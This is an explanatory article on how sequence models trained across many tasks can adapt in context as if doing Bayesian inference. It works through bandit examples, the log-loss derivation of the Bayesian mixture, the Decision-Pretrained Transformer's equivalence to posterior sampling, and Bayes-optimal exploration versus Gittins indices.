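# In-context decision-making as implicit Bayesian inference over tasks

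## Acting in a task one has not seen before

In-context decision-making is the ability of a trained sequence model to improve at an unfamiliar task by using a record of its own actions and their results, without any change to its weights. A sequence model is a neural network that receives an ordered record of events and outputs a prediction or a choice of action, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. One Bayesian explanation is that the model, having been trained on many tasks, uses the record so far as evidence about which of those tasks it is in, then acts on the resulting probabilities. Researchers call this inference implicit because, if the network follows Bayes' rule, it learned to do so in training and no programmer wrote the rule into it.

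### Bandits, regret and decision processes

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem on which the explanation makes definite predictions. The name comes from an old term for a slot machine. A player chooses among several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the player can learn about only by pulling it. In the Bernoulli version, every pull returns a reward of 1 or 0. The arms might stand for advertisements on a web page, with a click as the reward, or for treatments in a clinical trial.

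Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best so far, and exploration means pulling another arm to learn about it. A player who only exploits can get stuck. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows this with three arms that succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the player starts with the worst arm and wins twice. The player's estimate for that arm is now above 0.5, the estimate for the two untried arms, so the player pulls it again. More pulls bring the estimate closer to the true value of 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the player never finds out that both other arms are better. A player who keeps exploring at a fixed rate forever wastes pulls on arms that past results have almost ruled out.

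Regret measures what these mistakes cost. Write μ* for the expected reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) for the expected reward of the arm pulled at step t. The cumulative regret after T pulls is then

R_T = Σ (μ* − μ(a_t)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The player stuck on the 0.7 arm loses 0.2 per pull, or 20 over a hundred pulls. Because the formula uses expected rewards, a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce regret.

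In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, the player's action can affect the situation that comes next. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward rule, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step, as Lee, Xie and colleagues note in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For a fuller example, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, placed an agent in randomly generated mazes, with a reward of +1 for reaching a target and a penalty of 0.04 for every step. The maze and the target stayed the same for several episodes, so the best plan was to search in the first episode and walk straight to the target in the later ones.

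A task here means one fixed environment with its own reward rule, such as a particular maze or a particular pair of payout probabilities. The training procedure draws tasks from a distribution without identifying them to the agent.

### How a network with fixed weights can adapt

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves an agent by adjusting its weights in response to reward. The agents discussed here are also trained this way, but only before deployment. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on two-armed Bernoulli bandits. For each episode of 100 pulls, they drew the two arms' success rates independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At every step, the network received its last action, the last reward and the current step number, and chose the next arm. Over 20,000 episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm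 adjusted the weights to increase total reward. The researchers then froze the weights and ran the network on 300 new episodes.

The frozen network still improved within each episode. Its regret was lower than that of two well-known bandit algorithms: UCB, which favours arms with few pulls, and Thompson sampling, which picks arms at random according to its current beliefs. Its regret was higher than that of Gittins indices, a classical method for computing Bayes-optimal play. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's input and performance fell to chance, so the improvement depends on the record of rewards. The reported regret is an average over the five best of 100 hyperparameter settings, so it shows what the method can reach and probably understates the regret of a typical run.

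It may seem odd that behaviour can change when the weights cannot. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe a recurrent network by two functions:

s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t−1}) and y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t−1}).

Here x_t is the latest experience, s_t is the content of the network's memory, y_t is the output and w denotes the weights. Freezing w fixes the two functions, but every input still changes the memory, which can change the output. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, can also change its behavior with frozen weights, because at each step it computes its choice from the entire record of experience.

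The context is the record of actions, observations and rewards in the current task. In-context learning is improvement that comes from a longer context while the weights stay fixed. The term is most familiar from language models. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't include an instruction to name nationalities, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. This is harder for a bandit player, because the examples in its context depend on its own earlier choices.

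### Two arms and three pulls

The two-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. The prior, which is the distribution before any pull, treats each arm's success rate p as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If a player pulls arm A three times and gets two successes and then a failure, the likelihood, which is the probability of those results given p, is p²(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior density for arm A, 12p²(1 − p).

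This curve is the Beta(3, 2) distribution, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). For a Bernoulli arm, each success adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second. The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β), so the player should expect arm A to pay with probability 0.6. This is a little below the observed rate of two in three because, after only three pulls, the prior still shifts the estimate toward 0.5. The player has not pulled arm B, so its estimate stays at 0.5.

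Arm A looks better, but B's success rate is much less certain. For any value p of A's success rate, the chance that B's rate exceeds it is 1 − p, and averaging over the posterior for A gives a 40 per cent chance that B, the untried arm, is better. Whether the agent should try B depends on how many pulls remain and on how the agent turns beliefs into actions. Posterior sampling draws one task from the posterior and takes the action that is optimal in it, while a Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected total reward and counts the value of what it will learn from each pull.

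The order of the three results made no difference. Success, success, failure has the likelihood p²(1 − p), and so does failure, success, success. The posterior depends only on the number of successes and failures on each arm, which is four numbers. These counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the context can be discarded without changing the posterior. With two arms and two possible results per pull, there are about 10^60 different contexts of 100 pulls, but only 176,851 different sets of counts. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows the same thing for a coin of unknown bias, using a lattice of memory states in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state. Order is irrelevant only because the success rates stay fixed within a task. If they drifted, recent pulls should get more weight than old ones.

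The same three pulls support different conclusions under a different task distribution. Wang and colleagues also trained on bandits with linked arms. In the easiest version, there are only two tasks, each with a prior probability of one half. Either A pays with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, or the reverse. The results on A have likelihood 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if A is the good arm, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it is the bad one. The odds are nine to one, so the posterior probability that A is the good arm is 0.9. B's expected reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, although B has not been pulled. Exploring B also no longer has any benefit, because a pull of A reveals exactly as much about the task as a pull of B.

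On the Bayesian account, trained networks depend on a prior in the same way, and their training tasks serve as that prior. Two networks with the same architecture and context should therefore act differently if they were trained on different tasks.

### Where the idea comes from

Posterior sampling dates back to Thompson (1933), who wanted to use limited data to guide action before more could be collected. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, he proposed that the share of individuals who receive a treatment should follow the probability that it is the better one. (If the share equals the probability, arm B in the first example gets 40 per cent of the next pulls.) The idea received little academic attention for decades, though several people rediscovered it. In 2016, Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues independently trained agents with memory on large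 numbers of reinforcement learning tasks, an approach that Hochreiter and colleagues had introduced for supervised prediction in 2001. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that training such agents on many tasks leads the network towards Bayesian updates, and that its memory comes to hold the sufficient statistics. Xie and colleagues applied the Bayesian interpretation to language models in 2021, with a proof for a simplified kind of text in which each document has a hidden concept that the model must infer. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the best action from a record of interactions, and proved that under certain conditions the result is equivalent to posterior sampling.

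### Three claims of different strength

The claim that a network "does Bayesian inference" can mean quite different things, and people often treat evidence for a weak version of it as evidence for a strong one.

The behavioural claim is that the model makes the same choices as a Bayesian agent whose prior is the task distribution. For example, after two successes and a failure on arm A, the model should value another pull of each arm as that agent would, and the same should hold for any other record of pulls. An experimenter can test this without inspecting the model's internals by comparing its choices or regret with the agent's.

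The structural claim is that the network's internal states track the same statistics as the Bayesian agent, so that two records with equal counts lead to nearly the same state and someone with access to the network's activations could recover the counts from them. Mikulik and colleagues test this separately from the behavioural claim. They are right to, because a network could make the same choices as the Bayesian agent by storing the full list of pulls and recounting them at every step.

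The exclusive claim is stronger, because it holds that the network runs no explicit learning algorithm, meaning a general update rule such as correcting a value estimate by its prediction error. Researchers have disagreed about this from the start, and a single paper sometimes contains both views. Wang and colleagues describe the activity of their trained network as a reinforcement learning procedure in its own right. Duan and colleagues write that the weights encode a learning algorithm and the activations store its current state, yet they also argue that the agent must act on "its belief over which MDP it is currently in" (an MDP is a Markov decision process).

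Simple bandits do little to settle that disagreement, because Bayes' rule and error correction give the same estimates on them. If arm A gives another reward, its posterior mean rises from 0.6 to 0.667, which is also the old estimate plus one sixth of the gap between the reward and that estimate. One therefore can't tell from the network's choices or the counts in its memory which method it uses. The two methods differ on tasks that the training distribution excluded. If an agent trained only on arms with reward probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9 is given an arm with a reward probability of 0.5, a running average of the rewards will settle near 0.5, but an exact Bayesian agent can only shift its belief between 0.1 and 0.9, however many times it pulls the arm.

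## Why training on many tasks yields Bayesian prediction

The case for the Bayesian account starts with prediction, where a network forecasts what comes next but takes no actions. Here, a task is a source of data, such as a coin with a fixed chance of heads. Ortega and colleagues show that if a network is trained successfully on data from many such sources, its predictions will match those of Bayes' rule. The argument takes a few lines of algebra and doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

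### The derivation

For each training sequence, the procedure draws a task θ with probability P(θ), then a sequence of observations x = x_1, …, x_T with probability P(x|θ). The network reads the observations one at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next one. We write q(x) for the product of the probabilities it gave to the observations that occurred.

The log-loss on the sequence is −log q(x). With natural logarithms, an observation costs 0.11 if the network gave it probability 0.9, 0.69 if it gave it 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many sampled sequences, which approximates the expected loss

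L(q) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x|θ) [−log q(x)].

The task affects which sequences turn up, but θ does not appear inside the square brackets. One can therefore sum over the tasks first:

L(q) = −Σ_x M(x) log q(x), where M(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x|θ).

M is called the mixture. It is the probability of seeing x when someone picks a task at random and doesn't reveal which one. The expected loss is now the cross-entropy of q relative to M, and it splits into two parts, as Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, point out:

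L(q) = −Σ_x M(x) log M(x) + Σ_x M(x) log [M(x)/q(x)].

The network doesn't affect the first sum. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q(x) = M(x) for every sequence that can occur. (This follows from setting r = q(x)/M(x) in the inequality log r ≤ r − 1, which is an equality only at r = 1, and averaging over M.) So the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the mixture itself.

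A mixture may sound like a fixed average that ignores the evidence, but it adapts as soon as one asks it for the next observation. Writing x_<t for the observations before step t, the rules of probability give

M(x_t|x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ|x_<t) P(x_t|θ, x_<t).

This is the posterior predictive. Each task makes its own prediction, and the weight on that prediction is the task's posterior probability.

One of two coins is picked at random, with equal probability, and flipped repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The mixture gives probability 0.5 to heads on the first flip and 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 to heads on both of the first two flips. After one head, it therefore gives another head probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The first head raises the probability that the 0.9 coin was picked from 0.5 to 0.9, so the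 probability of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If θ* is the true task, the mixture's total log-loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task by at most −log P(θ*), however long the sequence. This is because P(θ*)P(x|θ*) is one of the terms in the sum M(x), so M(x) is at least that large. The bound is 0.69 for the two coins and 6.9 for a task with a prior probability of one in a thousand. If the task's prior probability is zero, there is no guarantee.

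### Why nobody has to program Bayes' rule

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 sequences from the two coins. About 500 begin with a head, and about 450 of those come from the 0.9 coin. The next toss is a head in roughly 405 of these 450 and in 5 of the other 50, which makes 410 out of 500. A network that has only learned how often each continuation follows each beginning will give a head a probability of 0.82. The training frequencies already contain the posterior, which is why Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as filtered by Bayes' rule.

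The resulting inference is called amortised because most of the computation happens in advance. An exact Bayesian predictor has to update the weight of every task after every observation, and most task distributions have no convenient formula for doing so. A trained network instead computes its prediction and its new memory state in one pass, but training it requires a long run on a very large number of samples.

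Statisticians use the same idea to analyse whole datasets. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) simulated many datasets together with the hidden quantities behind them, and trained a transformer to infer those quantities from the data. On real datasets, samples from the transformer's posterior were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method that must be rerun, often slowly, for each dataset. Their training loss uses the hidden quantities because the aim is to infer them, whereas in Ortega and colleagues' derivation the network is never scored on its inferences about the task and needs the posterior only to predict well.

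### The coin as a state machine

Now let the coin's chance of heads be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The mixture probability of one particular sequence with h heads and t tails is the integral of p^h(1 − p)^t over p, which equals h! t!/(h + t + 1)!. Dividing the value for h + 1 heads by the value for h heads gives the best prediction of another head:

(h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

A sequence of three heads and one tail has mixture probability 1/20, and the same sequence followed by another head has 1/30. The predicted probability of another head is therefore (1/30)/(1/20) = 4/6, while the observed frequency of heads is 3/4.

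The formula needs only the two counts, so a small machine can carry out the inference. Each state is a pair of counts and has a fixed prediction, and each toss moves the machine to a neighbouring state.

| State (heads, tails) | Predicted chance of heads | Next state after a head | Next state after a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 2/3 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1/3 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
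| (1, 1) | 1/2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

The states form a lattice because the order of the tosses makes no difference. The states (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same prediction but must stay separate, because another head raises the prediction to 2/3 from the first and only to 3/5 from the second. A predictor that stored only its last forecast could not tell them apart.

Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 LSTM cells (a common type of memory unit) on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long. They plotted the network's memory states along the two directions in which the states varied most. The points formed a lattice that closely resembled the theoretical one, although nothing in the training referred to counts. This is evidence for the structural claim that the network tracks the same statistics as a Bayesian predictor, but the comparison was only visual, with no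 numerical measure of fit. Ortega and colleagues also warn that the loss doesn't penalise redundant states, so two training runs can produce different machines, and a network may keep separate states for histories it could have merged.

Each state in the lattice corresponds to a posterior with a single peak, so no sequence of tosses can produce a posterior concentrated on only two chances of heads, such as 0.2 and 0.8. Genewein and colleagues tested this on LSTMs and transformers trained on coins whose chances of heads were uniformly distributed. They searched for an opening sequence that would make the network predict optimally for a half-and-half mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, and none worked. Sequences of arbitrary vectors, which correspond to no possible toss, also failed, but changing the weights could succeed.

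### What has to go right

The derivation is about the best possible predictor, and a real network may fall short of it in several ways.

Training can produce the mixture only if the network can represent it. Otherwise, training can at best find the closest approximation the network can represent, with each sequence weighted by how often it occurs. The remaining errors will tend to be on sequences that are rare in the training data.

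Training also has to find the optimum. A coin network that stops improving too early might predict 1/2 on every toss and show no in-context learning. Having too few training tasks is a different problem, because a network that has seen only ten coins can lower its training loss by treating those ten as the only possible ones. Its prior is then narrower than the distribution the designer intended.

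The memory must be large enough to hold the sufficient statistics. If it held only the latest toss, the network's best policy would be to predict heads with probability 2/3 after every head, even one that followed a hundred tails. For coins, the required memory grows slowly with the length of the sequence. In the worst case, no two histories are interchangeable, and the number of cases to distinguish grows exponentially with length. The memory must also start each sequence in the same state, or evidence about the previous coin will affect predictions about the next one.

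Finally, test sequences have to resemble the training sequences. Ortega and colleagues' network was never trained on an eleventh toss, so the loss did not constrain its behaviour there. Behaviour on tasks outside the training distribution is a large, separate question.

Genewein and colleagues accept that all of these problems could affect the largest language models, but still expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve.

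### How far from the Bayesian predictor

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, quantify some of these conditions. In their setting, the training procedure picks one of several families of functions, such as linear functions, then draws a function from that family. The network receives some inputs with their noisy outputs and predicts the function's value at a new input. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction is the posterior mean.

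For any predictor, the expected error splits exactly into two parts:

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even a perfect Bayesian has, and only a longer context can reduce it. In the coin example, after three heads and one tail, the posterior mean is 0.667 and the posterior variance is about 0.032. A network that predicted the observed frequency of 0.75 would add a Bayes gap of about 0.007.

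The main theorem bounds the gap for a simplified transformer that gives equal weight to every example in its context. If N is the number of training sequences, p the number of examples in each, and m the number of features that the network computes from an example, the expected gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of dimensions of one example, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the data. The first term is the error from the network's limited ability to represent the Bayesian predictor, and it shrinks as m grows. The second is the error from finite training data, which gets worse as m grows because there is more to learn. The last term falls only with the number of sequences, so longer sequences cannot fully make up for having seen too few tasks.

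The guaranteed rate is slow. With five input features and one output (d = 6), the leading term falls as (pN)^(−1/4) even in the smoothest case, with the best choice of m, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. This is an upper bound, so a real network may do much better.

The two authors also prove that uncertainty about which family a task comes from disappears exponentially fast as the context grows, provided each example gives some evidence against the wrong families. They tested this with a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. After three or four examples, its error was close to that of a Bayesian predictor that was given the correct family. It needed so few examples partly because the coefficients averaged 3 in one family and −3 in the other, which made the families easy to tell apart.

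A harder test with three families shows a clearer difference between the transformer and the exact Bayesian predictor. At the lowest noise level, after five examples, the transformer's mean squared error was 0.156, compared with 0.109 for the exact Bayesian predictor and 0.013 for a predictor given the correct family. The transformer's error had fallen from about 19, tracking the Bayesian predictor's, but was still about 40 per cent higher.

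No one has proved the bound on the gap for standard attention, in which the weight on each example depends on the content of the context. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent once the function is fixed. Words in a text depend on one another, and *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) identifies this dependence as the main difficulty in extending such analyses to language.

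### From coins to text

The log-loss derivation doesn't assume that observations are independent, since P(x_t|θ, x_<t) can depend on the whole past. Language models also train on log-loss, where each observation is a token (a word or part of a word). *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that any architecture that reaches the lowest achievable loss must use whatever information its context gives about the next token. At each position in a sequence, that minimum is the uncertainty that remains about the next token given everything before it. If the statistics of the source don't drift, this uncertainty can't grow as the context gets longer.

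In their analysis, predictive states play the role that counts play for the coin. A predictive state is a group of histories that imply the same probabilities for the entire future. They used these states to calculate how the loss should fall with position for several artificial sources. If a source can never produce two 1s in a row, a single token gives all the useful information. If 1s always come in runs of even length, the loss should fall exponentially towards its minimum. The loss of the transformers they trained converged to the predicted curves.

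A prompt is harder to explain because it often doesn't resemble any of the training text. A biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The prompt about Einstein and Gandhi goes from a nationality to another person's name, which biographies rarely do. Xie and colleagues asked when a perfect Bayesian predictor of ordinary documents would still infer the right task from such a prompt.

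In the model of Xie and colleagues, each document has a hidden (latent) concept, which corresponds to the task. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. A prompt consists of n examples of k tokens each, all generated from the same concept and separated by delimiters. The tokens inside an example are evidence about the concept, but the unnatural jumps between examples can mislead. Xie and colleagues prove that if the evidence inside each example outweighs the worst effect of the jumps, the posterior weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with n. The prediction then converges to the best one for the true concept. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding jumps.

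The proof assumes that the model has learned the document distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept is among those in training. To test whether real networks come close enough, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. Both became more accurate as prompts contained more and longer examples. Training on a single concept removed the effect, as one would expect if there is then nothing to infer. Training on random transitions removed it too, so having seen every pair of neighbouring tokens isn't enough. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training set.

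A better language model is not necessarily a more Bayesian one. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length 10, an LSTM reached 96 per cent accuracy and a 12-layer transformer reached 81 per cent, although the LSTM had a slightly worse loss on held-out documents (1.35, against 1.33 for the transformer). A 4-layer transformer's results also varied by 10 to 40 per cent depending on the order of the same four examples.

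This may happen because the expected loss in the derivation weights each sequence by its probability in training, and prompts like these are very improbable documents. Two networks with almost the same loss on documents can therefore behave quite differently on prompts. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did better because its step-by-step memory resembles a hidden Markov model. If so, architecture matters most for inputs that have little effect on the training loss.

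## How the training signal decides the way an agent acts on its beliefs

Prediction requires only the right probabilities, but an agent with the same probabilities still has to choose an action, and there is more than one sensible way to do that. Suppose a bandit has two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm B gives a reward of 1 on every pull in 30 per cent of tasks and 0 on every pull in the rest. The probability that B is the better arm stays at 0.3 until the agent pulls B, because A gives the same reward in both kinds of task. A single pull of B shows which arm is better.

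A posterior sampler, which draws one task from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one, tries B in the first round with probability 0.3, however many rounds remain. If it pulls A, it learns nothing, so it tries B with the same probability in the next round.

A Bayes-optimal agent takes the number of remaining rounds, T, into account. Pulling A throughout earns 0.6T. Trying B first earns 0.3 on average in the first round. After that, the agent earns 1 per round if B turned out to be good, and goes back to A for 0.6 per round if it did not. The total is

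0.3 + (T − 1)(0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.72T − 0.42.

This is more than 0.6T only if T is above 3.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries B first when four or more rounds remain and otherwise never tries it.

| Rounds | Always pull A | Try B first | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.78 | 6.52 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 71.58 | 71.30 |

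With three or four rounds, posterior sampling earns less than either fixed plan. In a long game, it loses very little. It delays the first pull of B by 2.3 rounds on average, and each round of delay reduces reward by 0.12, so its total reward never falls more than 0.28 behind the Bayes-optimal agent's.

The two agents have the same prior and update it in the same way, so if a network learns to behave like one rather than the other, the reason must be what its training loss measured.

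### Training on the best action

Lee and colleagues trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) to predict the optimal action. To make each training example, they draw a task τ from the task distribution and collect a context D of interactions with it. They then draw a query state, a situation the agent might face in that task, and label it with the optimal action a*. Choosing the label requires knowing the task, but the network sees only the context and the query state. Training minimizes the log-loss on the label, summed over every prefix of the context, so the network learns to predict the action whether it has seen one interaction or hundreds.

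In Lee and colleagues' basic bandit experiment, each task had five arms with mean rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each context contained up to 500 pulls. To vary the contexts, they chose random pull frequencies for each one and mixed in extra pulls of one randomly chosen arm. There were 100,000 such examples, each labeled with the arm that had the highest mean.

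The network can then play a new bandit online. It starts with an empty context, samples an action from its output probabilities, adds the action and the reward to the context, and repeats. It can also work offline from a fixed record that someone else collected, in which case Lee and colleagues have it take its most probable action.

It isn't obvious that this should produce an agent that explores, since no training example rewards exploration. For bandits, the proof takes a few lines. Under log-loss, the best output for a given context D is the frequency of each label among the training examples with that context. Those examples come from task τ with probability P(τ|D), and in task τ the label is a with probability π*_τ(a), which is 1 if a is the best arm and 0 otherwise. So the best possible network outputs

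M(a|D) = Σ_τ P(τ|D) π*_τ(a).

The right-hand side is also the probability that a posterior sampler pulls a, because it draws τ from P(τ|D) and then follows π*_τ. Sampling an action from the network's output has the same effect, so the network doesn't need to draw a task.

In the example with the 0.6 arm, 30 per cent of training tasks have B as their label, so the network tries B first with probability 0.3. In the uniform two-armed bandit, after two successes and a failure on arm A, B is the better arm in 40 per cent of the training tasks with that history, so the network pulls B 40 per cent of the time. The network explores because its prediction of the label is uncertain and it samples its action from that prediction.

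The labels show which arm is best but not by how much. Suppose arm A paid 0.2 instead of 0.6. B's expected reward of 0.3 would now be higher than A's, but A would still be the best arm in 70 per cent of tasks, so the network's output would not change. Taking the most probable action, as in the offline setting, would then select the arm with the lower expected reward. Ortega and colleagues (2019) make the general point that an agent trained this way is optimal for log-loss on the expert's actions, but not necessarily for reward.

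DPT's cumulative regret over 500 pulls was about the same as that of Thompson sampling and UCB. This fits the derivation, but it doesn't show that DPT uses posterior sampling, because UCB had similar regret without sampling from a posterior.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the labels, not the recorded behaviour, determine what the network does. Lee and colleagues used ten-armed bandits whose mean rewards all depended on the same two hidden numbers, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. They collected the contexts with a form of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The trained network came close to LinUCB, an algorithm that is given the structure in advance, and had clearly lower regret than the algorithm that produced its data, which it could not have achieved by only imitating that data.

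### Keeping to one guess for a whole episode

In a Markov decision process, sampling afresh at every step can be very inefficient. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is equally likely to be five steps to the left or five steps to the right. DPT adds new experience to its context only at the end of an episode, so at every step within the episode it would go left or right with equal probability. It would take 25 steps on average to reach one of the two possible goal locations. A true posterior sampler draws one goal location at the start of the episode and walks there in five steps. If the goal isn't there, it goes to the other location in the next episode.

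For their proof, Lee and colleagues therefore modify the training. The network also receives the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there, written (s_1, a_1), …, (s_h, a_h). In training, those states are random and their actions come from the optimal policy for the task. The network's implicit posterior becomes

P(τ|D, s_1, a_1, …, s_h, a_h) ∝ P(τ|D) × π*_τ(a_1|s_1) × … × π*_τ(a_h|s_h).

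Once the agent has stepped left, this formula gives zero weight to every task in which stepping right was optimal, so the agent keeps moving left.

By their Theorem 1, this modified network produces every possible sequence of states and actions with the same probability as a posterior sampler whose prior is the training distribution. This holds for any actual task and any context D. The proof goes through the episode step by step. At the first step, the network and the sampler both average the optimal action over P(τ|D). At each later step, the task the sampler drew must be one where its earlier actions were optimal, and the product above gives those tasks the right weights.

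The theorem assumes that the network has fitted the training distribution perfectly, that training covered every context that can arise, and that whoever chose the actions in D had no private knowledge of the task. In bandits, the modification makes no difference because an episode is a single step. For larger problems, Lee and colleagues tested the unmodified network, describing it as a convenient approximation, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those agents.

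If the assumptions hold, known results about posterior sampling carry over. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and K episodes, the expected regret is at most of the order of

C × H^(3/2) × S × √(AK),

up to logarithmic factors. Total regret grows with the square root of K, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The constant C is the largest ratio between a task's probability at test time and its probability in training. If a test task had zero probability in training, C is infinite and the bound is empty.

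### Training on reward

Duan et al. and Wang et al. trained recurrent networks to maximize total reward, without labels. Such a network has to choose its actions from the history alone. The policy with the highest average reward is therefore the Bayes-optimal one, which after every history takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the posterior over tasks given that history.

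The optimal value can be computed backwards from the last round. Write b for the current posterior and V_n(b) for the most an agent can expect to earn in n remaining rounds, with V_0 = 0. Then

V_n(b) = max over a of { expected reward of a under b + expected value of V_{n−1}(b′) },

where b′ is the posterior after seeing what a pays. The second term contains the value of information. Pulling B in the opening example has an expected reward of only 0.3, but it settles which arm is better. Each later round is then worth 0.72 on average, compared with 0.6 for an agent that never tries B. In posterior sampling there is no such term.

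The period over which designers add up the reward also affects how an agent acts on its beliefs. Duan and colleagues trained their network to maximise reward over a whole trial of several episodes in the same maze, and let its memory carry over between episodes. Had they maximised each episode's reward separately, a long search in the first episode would have been worthwhile only if it helped the network reach the target in that episode. In the example with the 0.6 arm, a network trained to optimality on three-round games should never try B, and one trained on four-round games should always try it, although the tasks and the posterior are the same.

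The classical benchmark for such agents is the Gittins index. *Reinforcement Learning*, an older survey, describes it as combining an arm's expected payoff with the value of the information from pulling it. A player computes the index for each arm separately and pulls the arm with the highest value. This is Bayes-optimal if the arms are independent, there is no last round, and rewards are discounted, so that a reward n rounds ahead counts γ^n times as much as one today. In the example, B's index is the fixed payment per round that would make a player indifferent between taking it and trying B with the option of switching to the payment afterwards. This index is 0.3/(1 − 0.7γ), which exceeds A's 0.6 if γ is greater than 5/7. If γ is read as the chance that the game continues after each round, 5/7 corresponds to an average game of 3.5 rounds.

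Wang and colleagues call the Gittins index optimal for a fixed number of pulls. Duan and colleagues claim optimality only for discounted rewards over an infinite number of pulls, and so does *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017), a later paper on the same bandits. The narrower claim is correct, because the index depends only on an arm's own record and ignores how many rounds remain. A trained network can therefore beat it in short games by exploiting sooner.

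With 50 arms and ten pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 6.8 on average, compared with 6.5 for their approximation of the Gittins index, 5.2 for Thompson sampling and 5.1 for random play. Thompson sampling barely beats random play because, with dozens of untried arms, at least one of their random draws almost always beats the draw for an arm that has just given a reward. It therefore uses nearly all its pulls on untried arms and has no rounds left to exploit what it learns.

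The same pattern appeared in randomly generated decision processes with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes, the network earned a reward of 156.2 and posterior sampling earned 138.1. Over 100 episodes, posterior sampling earned slightly more, 1,939.5 against the network's 1,913.7.

In theory, a Bayes-optimal agent cannot do worse than posterior sampling on average at any trial length, so the reversal shows that the trained network was not Bayes-optimal in the longer trials. The network also fell well short of the Gittins approximation on bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, earning 438.9 against 463.7. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same architecture on the Gittins approximation's choices, and it then performed equally well. The network could therefore represent a better policy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. Ortega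 and colleagues likewise expect Bayes-optimal play to be much harder to learn than posterior sampling, because there are no examples of it to learn from and the network has to improve its policy while still learning how much reward that policy earns.

### Actions that only provide information

The contrast is sharpest when one action is useful only for the information it gives. Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other nine give nothing. An eleventh action gives no reward but reveals the good arm. A Bayes-optimal agent with two or more rounds left takes the eleventh action first and gets a reward of 1 in every later round. A posterior sampler never takes it, because the best plan in any task it draws is to pull that task's good arm immediately. It therefore tries the arms one by one and wastes 4.5 pulls on average before finding the good one, or 49.5 if there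 are 100 arms.

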